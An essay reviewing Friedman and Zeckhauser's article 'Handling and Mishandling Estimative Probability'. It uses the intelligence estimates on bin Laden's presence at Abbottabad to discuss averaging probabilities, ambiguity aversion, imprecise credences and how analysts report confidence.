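# Friedman and Zeckhauser's "Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability"

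## The estimates given to Obama and the article they prompted

Intelligence analysts are seldom certain of what they report, so part of their job is to tell officials how likely it is to be true. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) ask how analysts should express that likelihood and how a decision maker should interpret it. Jeffrey Friedman was then a postdoctoral fellow at Dartmouth College working on national security decisions, and Richard Zeckhauser is a professor of political economy at the Harvard Kennedy School. "Estimative probability" is the intelligence term for what decision theorists call subjective probability, a person's degree of belief that a statement is true. Friedman and Zeckhauser examine the debate in spring 2011 over whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

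Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote the article in 2013. *Intelligence and National Security* published it online in 2014 and in print in 2015 (volume 30, issue 1, pages 77–99).

### What Obama heard

The CIA had found the compound by following a man it believed to be bin Laden's courier. Michael Morell, then the agency's deputy director, described the evidence in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. The compound had walls 12 to 18 feet high and no telephone or internet line. The residents burned their rubbish, while the neighbours put theirs out for collection. A third family living there never left, and its make-up matched that of bin Laden's family. But no source had placed him inside, and a drug dealer or other rich recluse might have lived in much the same way.

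In March 2011 President Obama gathered several advisers to lay out, as clearly as they could, the uncertainty about whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser take their figures for that meeting from *The Finish*, a 2012 book by the journalist Mark Bowden. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95 percent. Morell said 60 percent. Most people seemed to put it at about 80 percent, and the lowest estimates were 40 or even 30 percent.

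Morell attributed the spread in estimates to differences in past experience, telling Bowden that everyone was looking at the same intelligence. His own experience included the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence* quotes him comparing that case with the one about bin Laden: "the case for WMD wasn't just stronger — it was much stronger."

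Obama reportedly complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and that his advisers were offering "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He settled on even odds, saying "This is 50-50", according to *The point of the spear*, an excerpt from the book (Bowden, 2012). A week after the raid, Obama told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55/45 situation", The Washington Times reported.

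These numbers are hard to verify because the participants wrote almost nothing down. Ten years later, in a conversation for CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the former White House counterterrorism official Nicholas Rasmussen remembered meetings with no written agendas and calendar entries that read only "meeting". He and Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, both cautioned that memories like theirs may confuse the order of events. So Friedman and Zeckhauser had to rely on journalists, mainly Bowden, with Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* and David Sanger's *Confront and Conceal* as supporting sources.

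The best check predates all of those books. In July 2011, ten weeks after the raid, Michael Vickers, the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, described the estimates to the makers of *Zero Dark Thirty*. According to the National Security Archive's (2013) summary of the transcript, Vickers mentioned a doubter nicknamed "Mr. Forty Percent", put Morell at 60 percent and himself in an "80 percent camp", and also gave a figure of 95 percent. His account gives the same range of estimates.

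It is much less clear who gave which number, and when. *How It Went Down*, a 2012 account in Time by the political scientist Graham Allison, attributes the 60 percent to Morell's whole team and dates it to December 2010. In 2011, the Indonesian newspaper Kompas profiled a CIA analyst, "John", who was always among the most confident and whose estimate went as high as 80 percent. If he was the team leader, his highest estimate was well below 95 percent.

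The low figure, 40 percent, is the shakiest. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute it to a "red team", a group assigned to attack the prevailing view, and would give it less weight for that reason. Morell told CBS News that the CIA ran two such exercises. In one, the analysts questioned their own conclusion. In the other, four trusted outsiders reviewed the intelligence and reported that they thought bin Laden was there, though with less confidence than the analysts on the case. McRaven remembers another review, by the National Counterterrorism Center, whose director told Obama in late April that the chance was between 40 and 60 percent. (Vickers had placed members of that centre in the 80 percent camp.) If the 40 percent came from reviewers giving their honest opinion, the case for discounting it is weaker than Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest.

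Obama's memoir, *A Promised Land*, is of limited help. Ahmad (2020), in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad*, reports that Obama describes a "50-50 call" and that Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, called it 51–49. Ahmad takes the first figure as the odds of bin Laden's presence. But Clinton gave hers while listing the dangers of a raid, which sounds more like a judgment about whether to go ahead. Morell's 60 percent has at least some support, because the CBS interviewer attributed the figure to him in his presence and he didn't dispute it.

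### What the 60 percent measured

Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the decision maker knows the probabilities, as in their example of roulette. Some insurance comes close, because insurers have large amounts of well-behaved data. Under uncertainty, nobody can determine the probabilities precisely. Intelligence analysts nearly always face uncertainty. Those estimating the chance that bin Laden was living in the compound had no large set of similar cases from which to calculate it.

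Bin Laden either lived in the compound or did not, so Morell's 60 percent described how strongly Morell believed that he did. Two analysts with the same information can hold different subjective probabilities without either making a reasoning error, since they may start from different assumptions or trust different kinds of sources.

One might doubt that a hunch like this has a number in it at all. The standard answer in decision theory is a thought experiment with bets:

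1. Take a question such as whether the leader of some foreign country will fall by the end of the year.
2. Offer a choice between two ways of winning the same prize. Either you win if the leader falls, or you win if an experimenter draws a red marble from an urn of 100 marbles, 30 of them red and 70 black.
3. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader's chance of falling is at most 30 percent. If you prefer to bet on the fall, you think it is at least 30 percent.
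4. Change the mix of marbles and ask again, until you no longer care which bet you get. The share of red marbles at that point is your subjective probability.

Ideally both bets pay out at the same time, so that impatience does not distort the choice. Friedman and Zeckhauser only want to establish that a belief based on ambiguous information can still be stated as a number, and the test is enough for that if the person has a reasonably stable point of indifference. They are not proposing that agencies run betting markets on coups.

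The test does not measure accuracy. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Frank Lad, who writes on subjectivist statistics, as saying that whether such an answer is correct depends only on whether the person gives it honestly. An analyst can have a definite point of indifference and still be badly wrong year after year. Detecting this requires a record of past estimates to score, and they concede that agencies' systems for this are underdeveloped, largely because analysts tend not to state probabilities in a form that can be scored.

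### Words in place of numbers

The Abbottabad debate was unusual for the CIA because it included numerical probabilities. Kenneth Pollack, a former military analyst at the agency, described "a real injunction" against them in NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). He argued that a figure like 67 percent sounds precise and makes it seem that analysts know what will happen, when they don't. Reports of specific percentages in the bin Laden case surprised him.

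Friedman and Zeckhauser had already measured how rarely intelligence analysts expressed probability in numbers. Their earlier article in the same journal, *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), surveys 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates, high-level reports that draw on the work of several US agencies. Only 16 of these estimates (4 percent), written between 1964 and 1994, expressed probability quantitatively, even counting bettors' odds such as "1 in 5" and phrases like "close to even". The 2012 article uses the survey to argue that analysts should describe uncertainty instead of trying to eliminate it, whereas the later one examines a single debate and works out the logic of stating and combining probabilities.

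*It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016) restates this result as 96 percent of "key judgments" lacking a clear numerical equivalent. But the 2012 count was of whole estimates, and one estimate holds many judgments. An estimate that gives one percentage may express the rest of its judgments in words, so the share of unquantified judgments was probably higher than 96 percent.

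In 200 of the estimates (53 percent), the analysts examined one possibility and explained no alternatives. By a separate count, 70 estimates (18 percent) discussed a range of outcomes without indicating, even in words, how probable each one was. Friedman and Zeckhauser's favourite exception is *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*, a 1990 estimate that set out four scenarios for the following year on one page, each with a rough probability beside it.

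Part of their explanation is the way the profession thinks about success. Intelligence scholars and practitioners like to speak of an analyst's "batting average", a comparison that is supposed to make room for error. The 2012 article shows that it rewards false certainty. Suppose that in 2012 an analyst thinks it 60 percent likely that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, will survive the year in power. If she simply predicts that he will stay, and scores 1 for a hit, her expected score is 0.6. If she reports 60 and 40 percent, and scores whatever probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, she can expect

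0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

She does better by hiding her doubt, but that is a fault of this scoring rule, not of scoring in general. If the rule penalised the squared error of her forecast, her expected penalty would be 0.24 for the honest 60 percent and 0.40 for the flat prediction.

A standard vocabulary is the usual compromise between omitting probabilities and giving them as numbers. Sherman Kent, a CIA official, made the classic proposal in his 1964 article "Words of Estimative Probability". It would have tied a short list of terms to agreed ranges of odds, and the article's title became the name for all such terms. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme opens with a modern version, a scale of seven evenly spaced steps: remote, very unlikely, unlikely, even chance, probably or likely, very likely, almost certainly. The scale has no figures, so Friedman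 and Zeckhauser judge by position alone, reading "remote" as under 10 percent and "very likely" as perhaps 75. They ask why an analyst who must think of a number to pick the word should not just report the number.

### The theses, and the raid's success

In 2011, Obama got the numbers that analysts usually withhold, and he found them confusing. Pollack could fairly cite that as support for his view. Friedman and Zeckhauser instead think the confusion arose because the advisers did not combine their numbers and used the spread between them to convey two different things at once.

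Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number, or point estimate, for anyone choosing between courses of action, so analysts should state that number. They also argue that analysts should report confidence separately, as the estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move if more information came in within a stated time.

American forces killed bin Laden in the compound on 1 May 2011, and most people think Obama decided correctly. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this success does not show that the debate beforehand was sound or a model to copy, just as a bad outcome alone would not show that somebody had blundered. They cite the decision analyst Ronald Howard, for whom a good decision is one that fits the alternatives a person sees, the information they have and the preferences they hold; the outcome also depends on luck. Morell recalls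 that the White House adviser John Brennan made the same point in the last days before the raid, telling a meeting that if bin Laden turned out not to be there, it would not be an intelligence failure.

The reply is right, but it only rules out the raid's success as evidence. It doesn't show that the confusion did harm, and Friedman and Zeckhauser say they write without the urgency that followed the September 11 attacks or the Iraq weapons estimate. Obama ordered the raid thinking the odds were even. A simple average of the figures he had heard would have been higher, which would only have made the choice easier. Under a more cautious president, the same confusion could have stopped the operation. McRaven told CTC Sentinel that when he heard the figure of 40 percent in late April, he thought, "Well, this mission's off."

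## Why a range of probabilities implies a single number

Suppose an analyst has seen two estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, 40 percent and 80 percent, and finds them equally plausible. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this analyst should tell the president 60 percent. They also argue that a president choosing between courses of action should treat "between 40 and 80 percent" the same as "60 percent".

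### Two urns

Their argument uses a pair of urns. In one urn 40 percent of the marbles are red, and in the other 80 percent are. You draw one marble from whichever urn you like and win a prize if it is red, but you can't see inside the urns or tell them apart. Decision theorists call this a compound lottery, because chance first picks the odds and then picks the result. You are equally likely to choose either urn, so your overall chance of a red marble is

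½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60.

This is the expected probability, the average of the candidate probabilities weighted by how plausible each one is. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the analyst would contradict herself by giving any other answer. A figure other than 60 would give extra weight to either the lower or the higher estimate, but she has said that neither deserves it.

The weights can also be unequal. The man the CIA believed to be bin Laden's courier had reportedly told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before". If he meant al-Qaeda, the chance that bin Laden was in the compound might be about 80 percent. If analysts had misread the remark, it might be about 40 percent. An analyst who finds the first reading twice as credible is like someone drawing a marble from one of three urns chosen at random, two with 80 percent red marbles and one with 40 percent, so her expected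 probability is about 67 percent.

The argument has four parts:

1. A person who is unsure of the odds can still say how plausible each candidate probability is.
2. If nothing favours one part of a range over another, every part deserves equal weight.
3. The weighted average of the candidates is the overall chance of winning.
4. For someone who must choose now, two gambles with the same prize and the same overall chance are equally good, even if one has two stages and the other has one.

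The averaging is just arithmetic. If the other claims hold too, then "50 to 70 percent" and "20 to 100 percent" both amount to 60 percent. (The width of the range may still matter to someone who can wait for more intelligence.)

A president might want to lower the 60 percent estimate because raiding the wrong house would be a disaster. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that this confuses how likely something is with how bad it would be. Caution lowers the estimate when the event is welcome, like finding bin Laden, and raises it when the event is a terrorist attack. They think caution should instead affect how the president values the outcomes. If a successful raid is worth +1, a raid on the wrong house −1 and no raid 0, then at 60 percent the raid is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the president should order it. A president who dreads failure more might value a raid on the wrong house at −3. The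 raid is then worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the president should hold back, even though the estimate is still 60 percent. An analyst who quietly cut the estimate to 45 percent would be making that choice for the president, which is not an analyst's job.

Intelligence analysts also learn to avoid "single-outcome forecasting", which means predicting one future and ignoring the others. Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice is consistent with this, because averaging applies only to different estimates of the same probability, such as the chance that a country has no nuclear weapons. If the country is equally likely to have none or ten, reporting "five" would describe a situation that nobody believes in, so an analyst should report both possibilities and give each a probability.

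### Averaging the advisers

Friedman and Zeckhauser treat a group of advisers in much the same way. If Obama found the figures of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent equally plausible, he should have averaged them to get 69 percent, well above his estimate of 50/50. To reach 50 percent, he would have had to give the 40 percent figure eight and a half times as much weight as each of the others. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he leaned towards caution or, as people often do when a question is complicated, simply answered "50/50".

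They would not in fact weight the four equally, since they discount the red team's 40. Halving its weight gives

(½ × 40 + 60 + 80 + 95) ÷ 3.5 = 73 percent.

But the 95 came from the leader of the CIA's search, who may have grown too attached to the theory. Halving the weight on the 95 as well brings the average back to 69. Most advisers also seem to have said about 80, so the four figures don't represent equal numbers of people. If five out of eight said 80 and the other three said 40, 60 and 95, the average is 74. In this case, the choice between reasonable weights makes little difference.

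In other cases the choice of weights could make a large difference, and Friedman and Zeckhauser go too far when they say there is "an objective way to proceed". The averaging is objective once somebody has chosen the weights, but they concede that any method of choosing them will be subjective and contentious. Analysts could rate their own credibility or debate whose estimate deserves more weight. The team could also appoint a "synthesizer" to assess colleagues' estimates but not the intelligence itself. Friedman and Zeckhauser are more convincing when they argue that somebody has to do the weighing. If the analysts don't, it falls to a president who has no training in it and may barely know the people giving the estimates.

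Analysts who know that their numbers will be averaged may exaggerate to sway the result. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the team leader may have said 95 for this reason, expecting others to give much lower figures. If his honest figure was 80, he raised the average from 65 to 69. They reply that no procedure can remove the temptation, but that colleagues who notice exaggeration can give the exaggerator less weight. This works only if somebody notices. The median is harder to distort, and in this case it is 70 whether the leader says 80 or 95. Scoring analysts' estimates over the years would also help, if the scoring rule penalised squared error, because a habitual exaggerator would end up with a poor record.

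### When analysts have different evidence

The comparison with urns fails when two analysts each know something that the other doesn't, because the best estimate can then lie outside the range of their answers. With the urns, the chance of a red marble can't be lower than 40 percent or higher than 80, because you are drawing from one or the other.

Friedman and Zeckhauser recognise this, and assume that all the analysts have the same information. They illustrate the problem with two analysts estimating the chance that a country will attack its neighbour by the end of the year. Both start at about 5 percent. Analyst A learns that the country has secretly imported huge quantities of arms and raises the estimate to 30 percent. Analyst B learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser say only that each would presumably have gone higher after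 seeing the other's evidence.

How much higher depends on how the two findings are related. Suppose they are independent given the truth: for someone who already knew whether the country was going to attack, hearing about the arms would not change the chance of the exercises. Then the evidence combines by multiplying odds:

- The shared starting point of 5 percent is odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19.
- Analyst A moved to odds of 30 to 70, or 3/7, so the arms imports multiplied the odds by 57/7, about 8.
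- Analyst B moved to odds of 40 to 60, or 2/3, so the exercises multiplied the odds by 38/3, about 13.
- Together they give 1/19 × 57/7 × 38/3 = 38/7, which is a probability of 84 percent.

The average of the two estimates is 35 percent. A government relying on that average would think peace was more likely than war, even though the evidence pointed strongly to war.

The two findings are probably not independent. A country that feared its neighbour might buy arms and hold exercises with no plan to attack, so the second finding would add less than the calculation implies. But even if the arms imports added nothing to what the exercises had already revealed, the right answer would be 40 percent, so 35 would still be too low.

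Friedman and Zeckhauser's remedy is to brief everyone on the same material before asking for estimates. They think the main participants in the Abbottabad debate had probably seen the same basic evidence, and Morell said as much. But people who have seen the same evidence may not use all of it. They mention that some analysts distrust information that others gathered, and that someone who has spent a career with human sources may give them more weight than a specialist in intercepted signals would. If Obama's advisers were relying on different parts of the evidence, 69 percent was probably too low, for the same reason that 35 percent is too low in the war example.

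### Ellsberg's urns

So far the argument has assumed that only the overall chance of winning matters, but many people don't choose that way. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in a proportion you don't know. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

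Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix. This is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown odds when the bets are otherwise equal. Friedman and Zeckhauser call it a fallacy. They argue that someone who pays extra to bet on red from the known urn must think red has less than a 50 percent chance in the other urn. If the same person also pays extra to bet on black from the known urn, they must think the same about black. But every ball is either red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100 percent and can't both be below 50.

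Ellsberg agreed that no set of probabilities fits these choices. He concluded that people were also responding to how much they trusted their information. Some thoughtful people stuck to their choices after he pointed out the conflict, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice they were violating.

Ellsberg imagined a defender of those axioms objecting that a cautious chooser counts the bad possibilities twice, because her estimate already includes them. The chooser answers that she knows how little evidence supports her best estimate. She would bet pennies on it, but with more at stake she also wants to know how badly she could do if it is wrong. Ellsberg expected this attitude where evidence is scanty or conflicting, or where people's expectations "differ widely", which fairly describes the Abbottabad debate.

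If you can choose which colour to bet on, you have no reason to avoid the unknown urn, because tossing a coin for the colour gives you exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg excluded this by fixing the colour in each question, and noted that allowing it might change people's choices. Obama could not choose his side in this way, because a raid is a bet that bin Laden is there, and nobody was offering him the opposite bet. Without that second bet, it is also hard to show that a president who makes only one such decision is inconsistent, since it takes at least two choices to reveal the contradiction.

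### Beliefs without a single number

Some philosophers and economists reject the idea that a rational person must have a definite probability for everything. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a precise figure can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when the evidence is thin. On this view, a belief may be a set of probabilities with no weights. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that it can be more rational to admit you lack the information for a probability than to pretend you have it.

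This challenges the equal weights. An analyst may have no view about whether 40 or 80 percent is more plausible, which is different from comparing them and finding them equally plausible, and does not obviously commit her to 60. Improving one side of a comparison slightly can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose she can bet either on bin Laden's presence or on drawing a red marble from an urn with 60 red marbles in 100. If she is indifferent between the bets, a 61st red marble should make her choose the urn, but it may not if she can't compare them.

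Someone with a set of probabilities still needs a way to choose. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule that judges each act by its lowest expected value across the set. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions will choose as if following this rule. Levi's rule, roughly, permits any act that is best under at least one probability in the set. Ellsberg's proposal mixes the best estimate with the worst case, giving the best estimate more weight the more the person trusts it.

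With the same payoffs as before (+1 for a successful raid, −1 for a failed one and 0 for no raid) and a range of 40 to 80 percent, these rules give different advice:

| Rule | Calculation | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected probability | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | Raid |
| Worst case | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Don't raid |
| Levi | Raid is best at 80 percent, no raid at 40 | Either is permissible |
| Ellsberg's mixture | +0.2 and −0.2, weighted by trust in the estimate | Raid if the best estimate gets more than half the weight |

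The worst-case rule is weak here because the lowest estimate alone determines the advice, however many people say 80 or 95. If the president dismisses the 40 as the work of professional sceptics, and the next lowest figure is 60, the advice reverses.

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have single probabilities. He imagines someone who cares only about money and hears in advance that she will get two offers, one right after the other:

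- Bet A: lose $10 if it rains tomorrow, win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: win $15 if it rains tomorrow, lose $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. A person with a single probability of rain would never refuse both, because bet A is attractive if that probability is below 60 percent and bet B is attractive if it is above 40 percent. But if her probability ranges from 10 to 80 percent, Levi's rule can permit her to refuse each bet in turn. Levi accepted this consequence, whereas Elga thinks it plainly irrational.

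She could avoid the trap by always acting on the midpoint of her range, here 45 percent. Elga objects that this removes the point of having a range. If her evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45 percent, it is odd for it to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. His objection supports Friedman and Zeckhauser's view that analysts should drop the range and report the single figure.

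In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against the worst-case rule. Someone who follows the rule and looks ahead will take both bets, because she sees that taking bet A will lead her to take bet B and guarantee herself the $5, while refusing A will lead her to refuse B and end up with nothing.

The other relevant correction concerns midpoints. He credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that a person who bets on midpoints may not behave like anyone with coherent probabilities. Suppose bin Laden is in exactly one of three houses, and three analysts each give 80 percent to a different house and 10 percent to each of the others. The range for every house is 10 to 80 percent and the midpoint is 45, so the three midpoints add up to 135 percent. Averaging the analysts' estimates gives each house 33 percent, which is coherent.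 Friedman and Zeckhauser's weighted averages therefore avoid the problem, but their advice to take the midpoint of a bare range is not always safe. They suggest breaking a question like "Where is bin Laden?" into a yes-or-no question for each location, and the midpoints for those questions may not add up to 100 percent.

Elga points out that a person who follows the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the philosopher Roger White's example of a coin, which can be used to show how. Somebody paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes a statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You have no idea which is true. Suppose you win $3 if the coin lands heads and lose $1 if it lands tails. Before you look at the coin,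 heads has a 50 percent chance and the bet is worth $1 to you. If you look and see the statement, the coin has landed heads only if the statement is true, so your probability for heads now runs from 0 to 100 percent. Under the worst-case rule, you refuse the bet. You would also refuse it if you saw the denial, so you would pay up to $1 not to look. A president who followed this rule might have reason to turn away a free intelligence report.

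Philosophers still disagree about this. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply to Elga that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Friedman and Zeckhauser's claim that a range "always" implies a point holds for anyone who accepts expected value as the guide to choice, but it is hasty to call everyone else's attitude a fallacy. If a president wants protection against the worst case, the 40 percent matters to the decision, and an analyst who reports only 60 percent omits it.

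### What Obama meant by 50-50

Friedman and Zeckhauser treat Obama's "50-50" as a probability estimate that was too low. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not putting the chance at 0.5. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from their book *Radical Uncertainty*, they point to his next words, that it was "a flip of the coin" and that he could not base the decision on any greater certainty.

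Friedman and Zeckhauser mention that people have a habit of answering "50/50" to complicated questions. That habit fits this reading as well as theirs, since people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know". But Obama later spoke of "a 55/45 situation", which sounds more like an estimate. If Kay and King are right, Friedman and Zeckhauser lose their evidence that Obama gave the low figures too much weight. That doesn't affect the argument from the urns, because Obama still had to decide whether the chance was high enough to justify a raid.

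Friedman repeated the criticism of Obama in a later book, *War and Chance*, which a CIA officer writing under the pen name Charles Heard reviewed for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Heard (2019) calls it "fair enough" to say that the advisers' figures pointed to about two-thirds, and thinks policymakers who ask for numbers should be ready to use them or have someone with them who is. But Heard finds the book strangely detached from the way governments make foreign policy, where a good estimate helps with a decision but existing commitments, bureaucratic fights and domestic politics also shape it.

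Friedman similarly argues in *War and Chance* (2019) that assessing probability is necessary but not sufficient for a sound decision, because leaders must also identify the possible outcomes and weigh how good or bad each would be. With the payoffs used above, a president who accepted a probability of 69 percent could still have refused the raid if he thought a failure would be three times as bad as a success was good.

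## Confidence as a separate judgment

Obama could raid the compound, leave it alone, or wait for more intelligence. The value of waiting depended on how much more there was to learn, which he could not tell from a figure like 69 percent.

American intelligence agencies often label a judgment "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, to indicate the scope and quality of the information behind it. Official rules keep confidence separate from likelihood, but people mix them up. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, spoke of the bin Laden estimates as percentages of confidence. In 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), point out that this could have meant the claim was 90 percent likely to be true, or that it was 60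 percent likely and most analysts agreed it was probably right.

In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser object to the vagueness of confidence labels, but their more fundamental objection is that the labels don't show whether an estimate is likely to change. The president needs to know that if he can wait, though if he must choose now, a 60 percent chance should carry the same weight at low confidence as at high confidence. By April 2011, few analysts would have claimed high confidence that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, but the agencies had tried almost every available way to learn more, so their estimates were unlikely to change much.

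So Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report responsiveness instead. The analysts first fix a period, such as a month or the time needed to finish a particular collection effort. Then they work out how far their estimate could plausibly move in that time, and why. (Gregory Lewis later recommended reporting much the same thing under the name "resilience".)

### Three estimates of 70 percent

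Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine three reports that analysts might have given Obama in April 2011. All three put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 70 percent, but they differ on what that estimate might be at the end of the month.

| Scenario | Possible estimates in a month | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No information coming | 60, 70 or 80 percent, all equally likely | ⅓ × 60 + ⅓ × 70 + ⅓ × 80 = 70 |
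| 2. Small shifts | 5% chance of 0, 75% chance of 80, 20% chance of 50 | 0.05 × 0 + 0.75 × 80 + 0.20 × 50 = 70 |
| 3. Possibly decisive information | 15% chance of 0, 35% chance of 100, 50% chance of 70 | 0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.50 × 70 = 70 |

(In footnote 42 of the article, which gives these sums, Friedman and Zeckhauser swapped the ones for scenarios 2 and 3. Both come to 70, so the slip is harmless.)

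An analyst's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to give later. Suppose she says 70 percent today but thinks she is equally likely to say 70 or 90 next month. Her future estimates average 80, so she already has reason to say 80. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this to a share price. If investors expect the price to rise, they buy now, until it reflects what they expect. Asking analysts about responsiveness can therefore also reveal contradictions in their current views.

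An analyst can still think her estimate will probably go up. In the scenario with small shifts, a rise is three times as likely as a fall, but a fall would be larger. The rule also applies only to what analysts believe about the present situation. If bin Laden might notice the surveillance and leave, the chance of finding him there next month is lower than the chance that he is there today. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat his leaving as a change in the world, and for the president that risk is a disadvantage of waiting.

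They rank the benefit of delay as lowest in the first scenario and highest in the third, without calculating it. As an added illustration, take the payoffs used earlier: +1 for a successful raid, −1 for a failed one and 0 for no raid. Raiding at once at 70 percent is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A president who waits can raid or not, depending on the new estimate:

| Scenario | Expected value of waiting and then choosing | Gain from waiting |
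|---|---|---|
| No information coming | ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Small shifts | 0.05 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Possibly decisive information | 0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.55 | 0.15 |

If the delay causes a loss of 0.10, because bin Laden might flee or the secret might leak, waiting is worthwhile only when decisive information may be coming.

Information helps the president only when it leads him to call off a raid. With no information coming, the estimate never falls below 60 percent, so he would raid regardless and gains nothing. In the third scenario, he has a 15 percent chance of learning that bin Laden is not there, which avoids a loss of 1. Learning that bin Laden is definitely there would be reassuring, but it wouldn't change the decision.

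The size of the gains from waiting depends on the president's values, so he can't get it from the analysts alone. If he thinks a failed raid is three times as bad as a successful one is good, he will not raid at 70 percent, so good news can now change his mind. The gains in the three scenarios become about 0.07, 0.15 and 0.35. Their ranking never reverses, however he values success and failure.

### Three kinds of confidence

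In the 2014 article, responsiveness was the only kind of confidence that Friedman and Zeckhauser thought useful for making decisions. Their 2018 article, in the journal *Political Psychology*, keeps it and adds two others:

- **Reliability of available evidence** is how far a judgment depends on knowledge of the particular case, as opposed to the analyst's prior assumptions. A doctor may think a patient is very unlikely to have a rare disease just because the disease is rare, or because a long series of tests found no sign of it. The probability could be the same, but in the second case the evidence is much more reliable.
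- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely sensible estimates could differ. Climate scientists run detailed simulations that leave little room for prior assumptions, yet different models can give substantially different results.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is the same idea as before, and here a less responsive estimate counts as a more confident one.

Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that in standard decision theory the reliability of the evidence has no direct effect on which act is best. They think reliability still matters for ethics and politics, because many people believe a government should not do harm without concrete grounds. American criminal courts, for instance, do not let a jury convict on hearsay or stereotypes, however sure the jurors are.

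Calling low responsiveness "confidence" is awkward. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the example of whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030. Any answer is largely speculation, and reasonable people will disagree, but more study is unlikely to change anyone's estimate soon. They conclude that, in terms of responsiveness, such questions often provide "the strongest basis for assessing uncertainty". But an estimate can be unlikely to change because the evidence is already overwhelming, or because nobody can get any. A president gains nothing by waiting in either case, but he has much more reason to trust the estimate backed by overwhelming evidence.

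### The Syrian reactor

In 2007 American officials had to decide what to do about a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Dozens of photographs, some taken inside it, showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, told President George W. Bush that it was part of a nuclear weapons programme. In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), Hayden explains that nobody could think of another use for it. But the CIA had found no work on a warhead and no reprocessing plant, which Syria would need to extract plutonium from the fuel. So although Hayden had high confidence that the building was a reactor, he gave the finding that it was part of a weapons programme "low confidence".

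Hayden was describing the evidence, but he was nearly certain of the conclusion. An official tried to explain this to reporters in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), saying the label meant "not more or less sure", only that a smaller body of evidence supported the claim. The reporters kept asking about it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Cloak and stagger* called the CIA's performance "linguistic fumbling".

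Bush decided against a strike. Hayden recalls him saying that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, which low confidence in a weapons programme made very hard to establish. According to the Bangor Daily News article *The lesson Cheney didn't learn* (2011), Bush wrote in his memoir that Hayden's report "clarified my decision". Israel destroyed the reactor that September.

Friedman and Zeckhauser take this to show that a probability alone leaves out something a president needs. It does show that the label influenced Bush, but by the reasoning of their 2014 article it should not have, since confidence in itself should not affect how a decision maker sees the odds. The two positions can be reconciled if thin evidence changes the payoffs but not the probability. A president who bombs another country and turns out to be wrong will probably face worse consequences if he had little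 evidence, and Bush had already gone to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

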